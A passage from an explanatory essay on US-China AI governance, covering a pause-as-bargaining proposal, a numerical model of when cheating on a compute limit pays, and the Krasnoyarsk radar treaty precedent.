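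Neither summit produced a compute limit, a right of inspection or a penalty. The incident channel could still help under a later agreement, because a government that detected a suspicious training run could ask about it privately before accusing anyone. The next meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Lifland would use the American lead as a bargaining tool. The United States would pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. The threat to resume is fairly believable because doing so would then be in America's interest. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful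 AI first.

### Can an agreement last without a heavy penalty?

Two governments might keep to a compute limit because each prefers it to a race. Each would then need inspectors mainly to warn it if the other had changed its mind.

Suppose a government gains 1 unit for each month it keeps a head start secret, and loses 6 units from the race that begins when its rival finds out. It benefits from cheating only if the secret lasts more than six months. If inspectors reveal the cheating after one month, the government ends up 5 units worse off, even without sanctions. In this example, early warning provides much of the deterrent effect of a penalty without requiring a council vote or a threat that a government might be afraid to carry out.

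A Cold War case suggests that a government can put pressure on a treaty violator by withholding another agreement that both sides want. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on defences against ballistic missiles set no penalty for violations. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the violation for years. The United States made clear that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons, which both governments wanted, while the radar remained. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

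The correction took six years, which the United States could tolerate because one unfinished radar did not threaten it. A head start in AI might become valuable much faster, particularly if the new models speed up the research that produces the next ones. In the example, if each month of secrecy were worth 7 units instead of 1, cheating would bring a net gain even if inspectors discovered it after a month.

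The approach also depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. If its leaders put the harm from a race at 0.5 units instead of 6, cheating becomes worthwhile if it can stay secret for a month. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Some company leaders now talk as if they are that worried. VandeHei and Allen report that the heads of OpenAI called in November for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.
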